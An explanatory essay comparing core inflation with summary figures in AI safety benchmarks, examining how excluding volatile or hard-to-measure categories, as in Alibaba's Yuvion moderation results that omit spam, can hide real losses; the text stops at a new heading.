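# Core safety figures for AI models: what is lost when volatile or hard-to-measure harms are left out

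## What is a core figure, and why are categories dropped from it?

A core figure is a summary statistic that leaves out certain categories. The best-known example is core inflation. Statistical agencies combine the prices of what households buy into one index and report how fast it rises, which is called the headline rate. Many also report a core rate, which excludes food and energy, whose prices are volatile. In August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), US consumer prices were 3.4% higher than a year earlier, or 2.4% higher without food and energy. Energy prices had risen 16.3%.

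Tests of AI models produce summary figures in much the same way. A tester sends a chatbot thousands of requests for help with harms such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, counts how often it gives a harmful response, and combines the counts into a number that a buyer or a regulator can read. Results for some categories fluctuate from one test to the next, and some are hard to judge at all, so testers are naturally tempted to leave them out, as price statisticians do. Whether that is sensible depends on why a category is volatile or hard to judge.

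### How a price index adds up

A price index tracks how much a chosen group of purchases costs from one period to the next, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains. Each category in the group gets a weight, which is roughly its share of household spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* explains where the US weights come from: continuous surveys of what households buy, which since 2023 have fed into new weights every year, with a lag of about two years. The change in the index is then a weighted average. Silver (2007), in *Core Inflation*, writes it in more or less this form:

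headline = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the price change in one category, each w is that category's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for April, food had a weight of 13.56%, energy 7.09% and everything else 79.35%. Over the month, before seasonal adjustment, food prices rose 0.49%, energy prices 6.33% and the rest 0.42%. Multiplying each change by its weight gives contributions of 0.07, 0.45 and 0.34 percentage points, which add up to the published rise of 0.85%, allowing for rounding. Energy therefore produced over half of the month's inflation with about a fourteenth of the weight.

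The core rate leaves out the terms for food and energy and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1, which gives 0.42%. Silver points out that giving a category zero weight amounts to assuming that its prices changed by the average of the categories that remain. Anyone who reads April's core rate as the inflation rate is in effect assuming that gasoline rose 0.4%, when it rose 11%.

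### How a safety score adds up

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard test) for AI models from MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs benchmarks for the AI industry. The benchmark covers twelve harm categories, which are classes of harmful output or behaviour that testers examine separately. They include violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, defamation, and specialized advice on matters such as health and voting.

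The official test has 12,000 prompts, or user messages, with 1,000 for each category. In some, the user asks outright for something harmful. In others, the user tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The model responds once to each prompt, with no follow-up conversation.

A grader, which is a person or model given instructions, then decides whether each response is harmful. Human graders would be too slow for this many responses, so MLCommons uses a group of language models, some of which it trained on examples labelled by a vote of three people. The instructions affect what counts as a violation. For example, if a user asks for a story about a bank robbery, one robber may urge another to go through with it, but encouraging the user to rob a bank would be a violation. The violation rate is the share of prompts that draw a violating response, so lower is better.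 MLCommons computes a rate for each category and one overall, then converts them to grades from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system.

This figure also has weights, though they are implicit. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so each counts for one twelfth of the total, and a defamatory sentence counts as much as help with a nerve agent. The weights in a price index come from what people spend, so an outsider can check them, whereas these come from how many prompts MLCommons ordered.

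Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. They also object that raw rates treat all harm categories as equally common. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they put sexual content at about 5.9% of queries and self-harm at 0.05%. Testers don't necessarily have to weight harms by frequency, since a rare harm may be much worse than a common one, but they do have to choose some weights, even if they weight every category equally.

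The headline figure is the summary number for all the categories that the testers measured. The core figure is the summary number left after they remove named categories, which are called excluded categories. In an invented example, a model has a violation rate of 1% in eleven of twelve categories and 13% in the twelfth, privacy. The headline figure is 2%. If the testers exclude privacy, the core figure is 1%, even though the model's responses are the same.

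Such numbers would usually appear in a model card or system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. A card can leave a category out of its summary without using the word "core", which comes from price statistics. To spot the exclusion, a reader has to compare the categories in the summary with those in the tests.

### Volatile, policy-sensitive, hard to measure

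Price statisticians leave things out for at least three different reasons, and people often run them together.

Egg prices are volatile. When bird flu breaks out, farmers cull their flocks and egg prices rise sharply, but they tend to fall back once the threat has passed (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2023). A change like this is called a transitory movement, and it can be left out of a core figure because it soon reverses and so is a poor guide to the trend. If a price jumps and stays there, the change is a structural shift, meaning a lasting change in level or trend, and a measure of the trend should capture it.

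The case for dropping a volatile item depends on its past behavior. Silver asks for evidence that the volatility exists, that it has lasted and, preferably, that there is some economic reason to expect more of it. Canada's statisticians used a similar approach, choosing to drop eight components whose price changes had been more than one and a half standard deviations from the mean in at least a quarter of the 12-month comparisons over 15 years. Outsiders can rerun this rule, but it only tests for large movements and doesn't directly test whether they reversed.

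Mortgage interest has a different problem. A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, homeowners' monthly payments go up, and if the index counts those payments then measured inflation rises because the bank acted against it. Mortgage interest is therefore a policy-sensitive item: it moves mechanically when the body being judged by the figure uses its own lever. This is why Britain once set its inflation target on RPIX, the Retail Prices Index without mortgage interest payments, which the Bank of England's *What do measures of core inflation really tell us* gives as the target of the day. Volatility has nothing to do with it. Payments could climb as smoothly as you like and the argument would be just as good, because what it needs is proof of the mechanical link. (Mortgage interest is also one of Canada's eight volatile components, which shows how easily two separate arguments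 can end up attached to the same item.)

The cost of living in a home you own is also hard to measure. Owners get no monthly bill for shelter, and buying a house is partly consumption and partly investment, so it isn't obvious what price to record. The euro area's official index, the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices, has left out owner-occupied housing since 1999. Hill, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) note in *Consequences of Excluding OOH from the HICP* that it would be the largest component if it were included. US statisticians face the same difficulty but include the item anyway. Since 1983 they have estimated what the house would rent for (Davies, 2011, *Taking the Measure of Prices and Inflation*), and in the spring of 2026 that estimate made up about 26% of the whole US index.

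Europe's statisticians designed their index around the money households actually spend on consumption, not to measure the cost of living, and on that definition some omissions are legitimate (Wynne, 1999, *Core Inflation*). Even so, the European Central Bank's strategy review accepted that adding owner-occupied housing costs would better represent the inflation households face (Eiglsperger, Arioli and colleagues, 2022, *Owner-occupied housing and inflation measurement*). Dropping an item purely because it is hard to measure requires the fairly strong claim that even the best available estimate would make the total worse than leaving the item out. We can't infer an item's size, or whether it is rising or falling, from how hard it is to measure.

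Hard-to-measure items may also be missing from the headline figure itself. The European index is the headline rate, so comparing headline with core would not reveal that housing is missing. The MLCommons benchmark has similar gaps. Ghosh and colleagues list "untestable" hazards, such as environmental impact, among the things it ignores. They also list inaccurate medical advice, even though specialized advice is one of the benchmark's twelve categories. Graders check whether the response includes a disclaimer or a refusal and are told not to evaluate accuracy, so wrong advice passes if it includes a disclaimer.

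The benchmark also lets whoever applies the standard exclude a category because it isn't relevant to a product. For example, they may switch off sexual content for a product where adults want it. This is reasonable only as long as only adults use the product, and it requires an argument about who the users are, which data on volatility can't provide.

### Noise and real movement

Davies quotes a US price official who said one purpose of a core index was to remove "volatility or noise". The two words can describe opposite situations, even though they sound interchangeable.

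The US index is based on a sample of prices, so it has some sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the standard error of the monthly change at 0.04 percentage points, meaning that if it drew the sample repeatedly, about 95% of the results would fall within 0.08 points of the true figure. In April 2026 energy contributed 0.45 points, roughly eleven standard errors, which is far too much to be sampling error. Energy is volatile because its actual price changes a lot. Drivers paid the higher price at the pump, and the index recorded it accurately.

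A model's measured violation rate can change between tests even when nobody has altered the model. Suppose the true rate in some category is 5% and each test uses 1,000 fresh prompts. If the prompts behave like independent draws, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so one run could easily give 3.7% and the next 6.3%. Over 12,000 prompts, the same calculation gives about 0.2 points. A single category will therefore usually vary more between runs than the headline figure, even if the model stays the same.

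Besides prompt sampling, error arises because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions and because graders make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues found grader error to be the largest source they observed. Some of it is systematic. They built their grader to avoid passing harmful responses, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones and will tend to err in the same direction when the test is repeated. Yu and colleagues draw the standard distinction between precision, which is how stable repeated measurements are, and accuracy, which is how close they come to the truth. They argue that when a benchmark doesn't document its sources of randomness, an apparent improvement is hard to tell from measurement noise.

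Testers can shrink random noise by using more prompts and repeated runs, and they can use a better grader to reduce the errors that repetition leaves in place. If a category's score still varies after that, the variation comes from the model, and dropping the category removes information about how the model affects its users.

The Federal Reserve watches core inflation to judge the trend, but its goal is to stabilize overall consumer prices, including food and energy. The equivalent goal for an AI model is less harm in every category, including those left out of the core figure. Whether a better core figure means a safer model therefore depends partly on what happens to the excluded harms. There is reason to expect egg prices to come back down after a spike, since farmers restock. It is much less clear what would bring a privacy violation rate back down after a new version of a model had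 raised it.

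## What happened when one AI safety score dropped its noisiest category?

In June 2026, the security lab of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, introduced Yuvion, a pair of language models trained mainly to moderate content. *Yuvion LLM* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two averages of the same test results, one over five harm categories and a core figure over four. The core figure leaves out Spam and Flooding, the category where both Yuvion models scored lowest.

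The test measures whether a model can recognise harmful content, not whether it produces any. The model reads a text, such as a message on a shopping platform, and picks a label for it. A low spam score means the model makes many wrong moderation decisions about spam. Higher scores are better, unlike with a violation rate. The other four categories are advertising that lures customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, and pornography.

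### How macro F1 works

Ma and colleagues score each category by macro F1, a common measure for tests in which some labels are much rarer than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. A model that calls everything harmless is right 90% of the time and is useless as a spam filter. Macro F1 exposes this by scoring each label separately. Precision is the share of the messages a model calls spam that really are spam, and recall is the share of the real spam that it finds. F1 combines them:

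F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works out as twice the number of correct spam calls, divided by the number of messages the model called spam plus the number that are spam. Do the same for the harmless label, take the plain average of the two results, and you have macro F1. The model that calls everything harmless gets 0 for spam and 94.7 for harmless, so its macro F1 is 47.4 out of 100. (A second formula goes by the same name and can rank models differently, as Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed. Ma and colleagues print theirs, and it is the one described here.)

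Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that macro F1 doesn't reflect how a label's errors divide between misses and false alarms. This matters for the spam results. On a test with 100 spam messages and 100 harmless ones, a model that misses 40 spam messages and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones gets a macro F1 of 74.4. A model that misses 10 and wrongly flags 40 gets the same score, though people posting on the platform would find it far more annoying.

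Opitz also shows that macro F1 depends on the mix of labels in the test, so scores of 57 for spam and 94 for advertising aren't strictly comparable. Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem.

### Two averages of the same results

Ma and colleagues tested nine models: two of their own, five from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The "8B" and "32B" in some model names give the size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The core figure in the table is their Avg.*, which excludes Spam and Flooding.

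| Model | Core figure (rank) | Spam and Flooding | Headline figure (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 94.2 (1) | 57.2 | 86.8 (1) |
| Yuvion-8B | 93.1 (2) | 41.9 | 82.8 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 91.0 (3) | 51.5 | 83.1 (5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5 (4) | 68.0 | 85.2 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 (5) | 74.1 | 85.6 (2) |
| Qwen3-Max | 88.4 (6) | 72.8 | 85.3 (3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.2 (7) | 56.8 | 81.9 (8) |
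| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 (8) | 75.7 | 82.4 (7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 (9) | 60.9 | 77.0 (9) |

Yuvion-32B comes first with or without spam, but excluding spam widens its lead over the best model outside the Yuvion pair from 1.2 points to 3.2. Yuvion-8B rises from sixth to second. Ma and colleagues compare Yuvion-8B's core figure favourably with those of four larger models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4, all of which beat it on the headline figure.

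The comparison with the Qwen3 models is more worrying. Ma and colleagues name Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as the base models for the two Yuvion models, so each pair shows scores before and after Alibaba's safety training. The 8B model's spam score fell from 60.9 to 41.9, while its core figure rose from 81.1 to 93.1. The 32B model's spam score fell from 75.7 to 57.2, while its core figure rose from 84.1 to 94.2.

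Each category has a weight of one fifth, so in the 8B model the 12-point gain in the four categories other than spam added 9.6 points to the headline figure. The 19-point fall in spam subtracted 3.8, leaving a gain of 5.8. Someone who saw only the core figure, which leaves out spam, would think the training had helped about twice as much as it did and would not know that anything had got worse.

Ma and colleagues are open about the exclusion. They print both averages and all five category scores, give the formula and the reason for leaving out spam, and advise reading their composite scores alongside the breakdowns. They also acknowledge that Yuvion's advantage looks larger without spam.

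The overview chart on the first page shows Yuvion-32B's core figure, 94.2, but nothing in the caption indicates that a category is missing. The next panel covers a separate test of disguised content, and its average includes spam. Based on the published category scores, dropping spam there too would have widened Yuvion-32B's lead over GPT-5.4 from 1.7 points to about 3, so the team doesn't seem to have removed spam wherever doing so helped.

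### The case for noise

Ma and colleagues say spam was excluded because its boundary is unclear. Flooding can look much like harmless text that is repetitive or carries little information, and some ordinary exchanges on shopping sites superficially resemble spam. The researchers say this makes the labels more ambiguous and the category "substantially noisier than the other four categories".

Alibaba's products partly support this. Alibaba Cloud's */green/text/scan* moderation service has separate labels for spam, flooding and meaningless content, while its *Text moderation enhanced plus* has a single label for "potentially meaningless spam content". If the company divides these categories differently for different customers, its moderators could reasonably disagree about how to divide them too.

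The spam scores also look erratic. All nine models did worst on spam, and their scores range over 34 points, compared with 12 to 16 points in each of the other categories. Ma and colleagues describe performance on spam as unstable for all models. But they report only one score per model, so their results show differences between models and can't show whether any one model's score varies between tests. A price statistician would want to see that kind of variation before calling an item volatile.

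Their account of the labels also isn't entirely consistent. They describe this part of their benchmark as made up of standard expressions that are "semantically clear and annotation-consistent", yet they leave one category out of the average because it is too ambiguous.

The best evidence against a real loss comes from the test of disguised content. An automated system rewrites harmful messages to get past a model, for example by using coded words or euphemisms. The score multiplies the share of rewrites that get through by how well they keep their original meaning, so lower is better. On spam, Yuvion-8B had the best score of the six models tested, 23.5, compared with 32.6 for Qwen3-8B. A model that had lost the ability to recognize spam would probably not score this well.

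However, this second test counts only harmful content that gets through. A model that flagged every message as spam would get a perfect score. If training made Yuvion-8B too quick to call repetitive text spam, it would do well on this test and badly on macro F1, which penalises false alarms. The results show this pattern. Ma and colleagues found very few false alarms on ordinary chatbot instructions (0.29% for Yuvion-8B), but those instructions have little in common with borderline chatter on a shopping site. The larger model's results also provide less support for the noise interpretation, since Yuvion-32B scored 29.1 on disguised spam, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's 29.3.

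### The case for a real loss

The two sizes fell by 19.0 and 18.5 points. A single fall might come from an unlucky training run, but two similar falls are harder to attribute to chance.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation unless the test was tiny, and Ma and colleagues don't give its size. If the scores were plain accuracy, a fall from 61% to 42% would be within two standard errors only if the test had about 50 messages or fewer. This is a rough guide because macro F1 behaves somewhat differently, but 50 messages would be a very small test for a company with access to as much spam as Alibaba.

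Random labelling mistakes don't explain the fall well either. Suppose there are two possible labels, and moderators choose the wrong one for a share ε of the messages, regardless of content. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 18. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that handle images as well as text, similarly argues that random label swaps can only shrink a gap it reports. The formula isn't exact for macro F1, but it suggests that noisy labels should bring models' scores closer together, whereas the scores on spam are much further apart than in any other category.

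Mistakes that follow a pattern, however, could enlarge a gap, according to the audit. If the moderators tended to label borderline messages as spam while Yuvion's training material treated them as harmless, both Yuvion models would have learned to do the same and would lose points on those messages. The two falls make bad luck in training unlikely, but they are not independent evidence, because both models had the same kind of training and were tested against the same labels.

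Some results hint at such a mismatch. Alibaba has a separate in-house test for recognising meaningless or low-quality text, which is said to be hard to tell from spam. Yuvion's training raised the 8B model's score on this test from 61.8 to 71.3 and the 32B model's from 66.3 to 77.9, so it can't have damaged their general ability to recognise such text. Other models also score poorly on spam. Qwen3.5-27B and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, both from a newer generation of Alibaba's general models, score below even the small Qwen3-8B on spam, although they beat it comfortably in every other category. Newer models may classify spam differently from the people who labelled the test.

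Based on the published numbers, a lasting change in the models is more likely than noise. It is less certain that the change was for the worse, because that depends on whether the labels or the models are right about the borderline messages. A platform that accepts the labels, however, would get more wrong decisions about spam from Yuvion than from the model Yuvion was built from.

### What would settle it

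Five professional moderators labelled the benchmark's samples. Two judged each sample independently, and a third stepped in where necessary. The team should therefore be able to calculate how often the first two agreed in each category, but it hasn't published those rates. They would be the most direct evidence for its claim that spam is more ambiguous. If the moderators agreed about as often on spam as on gambling, the case for dropping spam would be weak.

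Relabelling could go further, because wrong labels can account for a large part of a model's apparent failure. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter that flags unsafe requests to chatbots, provides a precedent. The filter's developers re-examined 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. The figure was 77% among harmful requests the filter had supposedly missed, such as "Tell me a joke about men", but only 3% among supposed false alarms. After the corrections, the miss rate of the filter's smaller version fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

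But those developers judged the cases by their own policy and reviewed only those where the filter and the label disagreed. They call the corrected figures conservative because they still counted unclear and unreviewed cases as errors. Even so, this kind of review is bound to favour the filter, because it can't find cases where the filter and the label were both wrong. For spam, new moderators would need to label the whole test without seeing any model's answers. The team could then rescore the Qwen3 and Yuvion models on the messages where the moderators agree, and if the 19-point fall remained, that would rule out ambiguous labels as the cause.

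Another option is to keep the unclear cases and label them as unclear. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety filter with a "controversial" label, which its developers count as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose one. Scoring the spam test both ways would show how much of the fall depends on how unclear cases are counted. If Yuvion does worse than Qwen3 both ways, the way those cases are counted doesn't explain the fall.

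Ma and colleagues set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so they would learn little from running the same test again. They would need a new sample of messages to measure sampling error, and new training runs to find out whether the fall happens every time.

The easiest check requires no new data, only the counts of misses and false alarms behind the spam scores. If Yuvion-8B's extra errors are mostly false alarms, being stricter about what it flags as spam would explain both its poor macro F1 and its good result on disguised spam. If they are mostly misses, the model is failing to catch ordinary spam even though it ranks second of nine on the core figure.

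## Does inflation without food and energy show the trend?

Alibaba's researchers had one spam score per model to judge whether spam was too noisy to count. Economists have about fifty years of monthly food and energy prices, so they can check whether leaving out a volatile category shows the trend. Most accept leaving out gasoline, at least for short-run purposes, but they still disagree about the other excluded items and about what happens when the prices of excluded items rise and stay high.

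### Where the measure came from

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a consumer price index without food in 1957, because weather and the seasons made food prices so volatile. An index without food and energy followed after oil prices soared in the early 1970s. Almuzara and Sbordone (2024), in *Measurement and Theory of Core Inflation*, report that the Cost of Living Council, which President Nixon had set up to run his wage and price controls, requested the new index. They date it to April 1977, but Wynne (2008) found it in the Bureau's report for December 1975. Scott, Mustre-del-Río and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Time to Add Food-at-Home Inflation to Measures of Core Inflation?*, note that Federal Reserve staff forecasts regularly included inflation without food and energy from February 1975.

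That same year, the economist Robert Gordon observed in *Alternative Responses of Policy to External Supply Shocks* (1975) that shortages of food and oil in 1973 and 1974 had raised inflation and cut workers' real incomes at the same time. He suggested that inflation caused by shortages may need a different response from inflation caused by too much spending, since higher interest rates don't increase the supply of oil or grain. To respond differently, a central bank has to be able to tell the two kinds of inflation apart.

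Otto Eckstein, of the forecasting firm Data Resources, published the first formal definition of core inflation in 1981. Oddly, it doesn't involve leaving out food and energy. As Wynne recounts, Eckstein split inflation into three parts:

measured inflation = core + demand + shock

The core part was the trend in production costs. In *Defining the rate of underlying inflation*, Callahan (1981) describes how it is calculated, with 65% of the weight on the trend in labor costs per unit of output and 35% on the trend in the cost of capital. Wynne asks why, if core inflation is only trend or expected inflation, we shouldn't look at direct measures of those.

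Callahan, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared six measures then in circulation. In 1979 consumer prices rose 13.3%. The index without food and energy rose 11.3%, Eckstein's measure rose 8.1%, and the lowest of the six rose 7.1%. Anyone who wanted a lower number could find one, and Callahan joked that some proposals were heading toward an index that left out everything rising faster than average.

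The version without food and energy became the main measure of core inflation, at least in public. In July 2004 the Federal Reserve began publishing forecasts of core inflation in its reports to Congress. The Fed uses the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which is different from the index in the news. Its weights change every month as people's spending changes. In January 2012 the Fed announced an explicit target of 2% for headline PCE inflation (Verbrugge, 2021). Most research on core inflation also uses the PCE index.

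### The case for it

Interest rates often take a year or more to affect prices. Suppose a hurricane closes some refineries and gasoline prices jump. If the central bank raises interest rates in response, the refineries will probably be running again before the higher rates have much effect, and the bank will have slowed the economy to fight inflation that has already ended. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, and his co-authors made a related argument in a 1999 passage that Wynne quotes. They leaned toward a core index as a central bank's official target because it would follow the more persistent part of inflation and help the bank explain to the public that not every price shock leads to permanently higher inflation.

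Core inflation is steadier than headline inflation. Fernando Martin's *Between Headline and Core* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) compares the two PCE rates from January 2001 to May 2026. Headline inflation averaged 2.2% and core 2.1%, but the variance of core was about half as large. Core therefore works fairly well if the goal is only a steadier series with nearly the same long-run average.

The list of excluded items is also fixed. Two Federal Reserve economists, quoted in Tooze's *Chartbook 327*, describe it as items judged to be more volatile on average and more prone to shocks of their own. Because the items are chosen for their average volatility, food and energy stay out in calm months as well as volatile ones, and officials can't drop a category because this month's number was embarrassing. Anyone with the published data can recalculate the figure and see which item moved it.

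Core inflation proved useful in 2026 because readers of the headline figure alone could have attributed the whole rise in inflation to oil. Oil prices rose sharply with the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and headline inflation rose with them. Core inflation also rose, though by less, and Martin takes that as a hint of other pressures that may not ease when the oil market recovers.

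### Gasoline and everything else

The most thorough attack comes from Randal Verbrugge of the Cleveland Fed. Verbrugge (2022), in *Is it Time to Reassess the Focal Role of Core PCE Inflation*, begins by asking whether the list still does what its inventors wanted, which was to take out the items that make inflation jump about. (Verbrugge also helped develop one of the rival measures, so he isn't a neutral party, but he reports results that go against him.)

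An item can disturb the index only if its price moves a lot and people spend a fair amount on it. Verbrugge therefore multiplied each item's volatility by its weight, using monthly data from 1985 to 2019. Gasoline scored highest, at 1.53. The next five are all in core: financial service charges (0.34), air travel (0.22), the spending of nonprofit institutions on households (0.21), women's and girls' clothing (0.20) and owner-occupied housing (0.19). Among the top fifteen items, those in core have 90% as much total weighted volatility as those left out.

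This ranking doesn't account for prices moving together, so he also removed items from the index one at a time, in order of their contribution to its volatility. The standard deviation of monthly headline inflation, at an annual rate, was 2.28 percentage points. Removing gasoline cut it by 0.98 points, and removing the next item, financial charges, cut it by only another 0.04. Only five of the first fifteen items removed are on the official list.

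Excluding a component can also make measured inflation more volatile. Removing owner-occupied housing, which has a large weight and a steady inflation rate, raises the standard deviation of 12-month inflation from 1.09 to 1.20, because everything else then has more weight.

Verbrugge concludes that the list of excluded items is out of date. The numbers support that, but as long as gasoline is on the list, the other items seem to matter little for monthly volatility. It is also hard to draw up a better list. With hindsight, Verbrugge could choose fifteen items whose removal cut the typical error in tracking a five-year average of inflation from 0.39 points to 0.32. But a list fitted to past results will nearly always look good on those same results. When Alan Detmeister searched through many possible lists in a 2012 study, the alternatives did no better than the official one on data that had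 not been used to choose them.

### When the excluded prices keep rising

Volatility is the lesser of Verbrugge's complaints. The more serious one is that excluded prices can have trends of their own. The arithmetic is simple. If food and energy have a combined weight w and their prices rise at rate x, then

headline = (1 − w) × core + w × x

and therefore

headline − core = w × (x − core)

The gap depends on whether food and energy prices rise faster than other prices, not on how volatile they are. If they rise faster for ten years, core inflation will be too low throughout that time.

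Verbrugge found that the ten-year moving average of energy prices relative to core prices rose by over 50% between 2003 and 2015. From 2000 to 2015, core inflation averaged 0.17 points a year below headline. Food and energy make up about an eighth of the PCE index, so their prices were rising roughly 1.4 points a year faster than the rest. By 2015, a household whose income had kept pace with core inflation would have fallen about 2.5% behind overall prices.

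A gap of 0.17 points is arguably small next to a target of 2%, and it nearly disappears over the whole period from 1985 to 2019, when headline inflation averaged 2.25% and core 2.24%. Verbrugge calls this "not very relevant", and I think most central bankers would have to agree, since they don't set interest rates for a thirty-five-year average.

The gap between core and headline inflation also changes sign. Over one ten-year period, core averaged 0.49 percentage points a year below headline, and over another it averaged 0.23 points above. If the error were constant, economists could add it back. Because it varies, Verbrugge's suggested correction for core requires a projection of food and energy prices thirty months ahead, and core excludes those prices because they are so erratic.

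Food and energy shocks can also raise core inflation later. According to Callahan's figures, consumer prices rose 8.8% in 1973, but only 4.7% without food and energy. A year later the two rates were 12.2% and 11.3%. Callahan says this can happen because firms that use fuel pass on the cost, and unions bargain over the inflation their members have experienced, whatever caused it. Someone who looked only at the core rate in 1973 would have had little warning of the rise. Other things were also pushing up prices in 1974, so we can't attribute the whole jump to food and oil.

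The Bank of Canada's rules addressed this problem. In a 2006 document quoted by Wynne, the bank called core inflation a useful guide to the extent that total inflation could be expected to converge to it. If the bank expected lasting changes in the excluded prices, total inflation would take precedence. That principle seems right to me, though someone still has to decide which changes will last.

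### Bullard's objection

James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, called for the Fed to drop its emphasis on core inflation altogether in *Measuring Inflation: The Core Is Rotten* (2011). Americans visit gas stations and grocery stores more often than almost any other business, and he thought the Fed damaged its credibility by seeming to exclude the prices they knew best. In the speech the article was based on, also titled *Measuring Inflation* (2011), he argued that overall inflation reflects the prices households actually pay, and that a central bank can and should control it over the medium term.

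Bullard and Bernanke disagree about how people respond to explanations. Bernanke and his co-authors expected a core index to help a central bank explain why it wasn't reacting to a jump in oil prices. Bullard expected households to conclude that the bank was out of touch with what they pay for groceries. Both views could easily be true of different audiences.

Bullard also rejected the claim that core inflation is a good predictor of future headline inflation, calling it "wrongheaded, as well as wrong". The Capital Spectator's *Is The Core Inflation Concept Rotten?*, a reply on a financial blog, agreed that core is an imperfect predictor but objected that rejecting it entirely would mean dismissing decades of research. Verbrugge shares Bullard's worry about credibility but is less dismissive of core as a predictor, mentioning a 2013 study that gave it a modest edge and describing the more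 recent evidence as decidedly mixed. The evidence is therefore too mixed to call the claim wrong or to treat core as a proven forecaster.

### When the items left in are the volatile ones

Because the remaining categories gain weight, a shock to one of them moves a core figure more than the headline. Verbrugge's best example is from the financial crisis. Many financial services have no visible price, so statisticians estimate one, and in this period the estimates moved with the stock market. They lowered core PCE inflation by more than 0.6 points in the first half of 2009 and raised it by about 0.4 in 2010. As a result, core inflation appeared to rebound in late 2009 and early 2010, while other measures of the trend kept falling until late 2010.

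Revisions made this worse. The first estimate of core inflation for the year to December 2009 was 1.45%, which was revised to 1.77% within six months.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale after the pandemic. In April 2021 the price of renting a car or truck rose at an annual rate of more than 500%, and the price of used cars and trucks rose at 215%. Core inflation includes both at full weight. By January 2022, headline consumer price inflation had reached 7.5%, the highest since 1982, and core inflation was 6%, according to *Why do we care about "core" inflation?* (Ryssdal and Corban, 2022). Core items make up about four fifths of the consumer price index, so they accounted for nearly 5 of the 7.5 percentage points.

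Economists spent much of 2021 arguing about whether this inflation would pass, in two camps that became known as "team transitory" and "team persistent". Core inflation is meant to separate passing changes from lasting ones, but its design kept it from helping here. It excludes food and energy because of the oil shocks of the 1970s, whereas the 2021 shock hit car prices, which core inflation includes.

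### Leaving out whatever moved most

Economists can also rank each month's price changes from the largest fall to the largest rise and discard the extremes, rather than choosing in advance which items to exclude. The Cleveland Fed publishes median inflation, which keeps only the category in the middle of the ranking, counting by weight. The Dallas Fed publishes a trimmed mean, which discards 24% of the weight from the bottom of the ranking and 31% from the top, then averages the remaining 45%.

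Suppose five categories have equal weight, and in one month their prices change by −10%, 1%, 2%, 3% and, for gasoline, 40%. Headline inflation is the plain average, 7.2%. Dropping gasoline gives a core rate of −1%, because the 10% fall is still included and now has a quarter of the weight. The median is 2%, and the trimmed mean, splitting categories at the cut-offs, is about 1.8%. A person asked how fast prices were generally rising that month would probably also say 2%.

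The Dallas Fed trims more from the top because unusually large price falls have been more common than unusually large rises, so an even trim would give too high an answer. Because the trim is fixed while this imbalance varies over time, the trimmed mean and the median each have a changing bias. From 1985 to 2019 median inflation averaged 2.71%, almost half a point above headline. Even after Verbrugge subtracts half a point, the median's ten-year gap varies over a range of 0.72 points, the same as core's. The trimmed mean's gap varies less, over a range of 0.51 points.

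(A safety report that trimmed its results in this way would throw out its worst category every time, so the method may not carry over.)

To find out which measure is the better guide, Verbrugge looked at what happens when they disagree. If core inflation is above the trimmed mean, either core should fall or the trimmed mean should rise, and whichever moves was presumably the one that had strayed. Using quarterly data from 2005 to 2019, he estimated an equation of this form:

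core now = a + b₁ × core last quarter + b₂ × core two quarters ago + λ × (core − trimmed mean, last quarter)

He estimated λ at −0.37, with a standard error of 0.16. So if core was one point above the trimmed mean last quarter, it tends to be 0.37 points lower this quarter than you would expect from its own recent past. In the matching equation for the trimmed mean, the effect of the gap was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the gap closes mainly through changes in core. The results for the median were much the same.

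This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against core inflation, but it stops in 2019. Almuzara and Sbordone show that in 2021 the trimmed mean and the median rose later than core did. Both measures leave out extreme price changes, which kept them steady in April 2021 when rental car prices jumped. But the broad rise in prices began with a few extreme ones, so the two measures were slow to register it and would have reassured people while inflation was spreading.

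### Which one forecasts better

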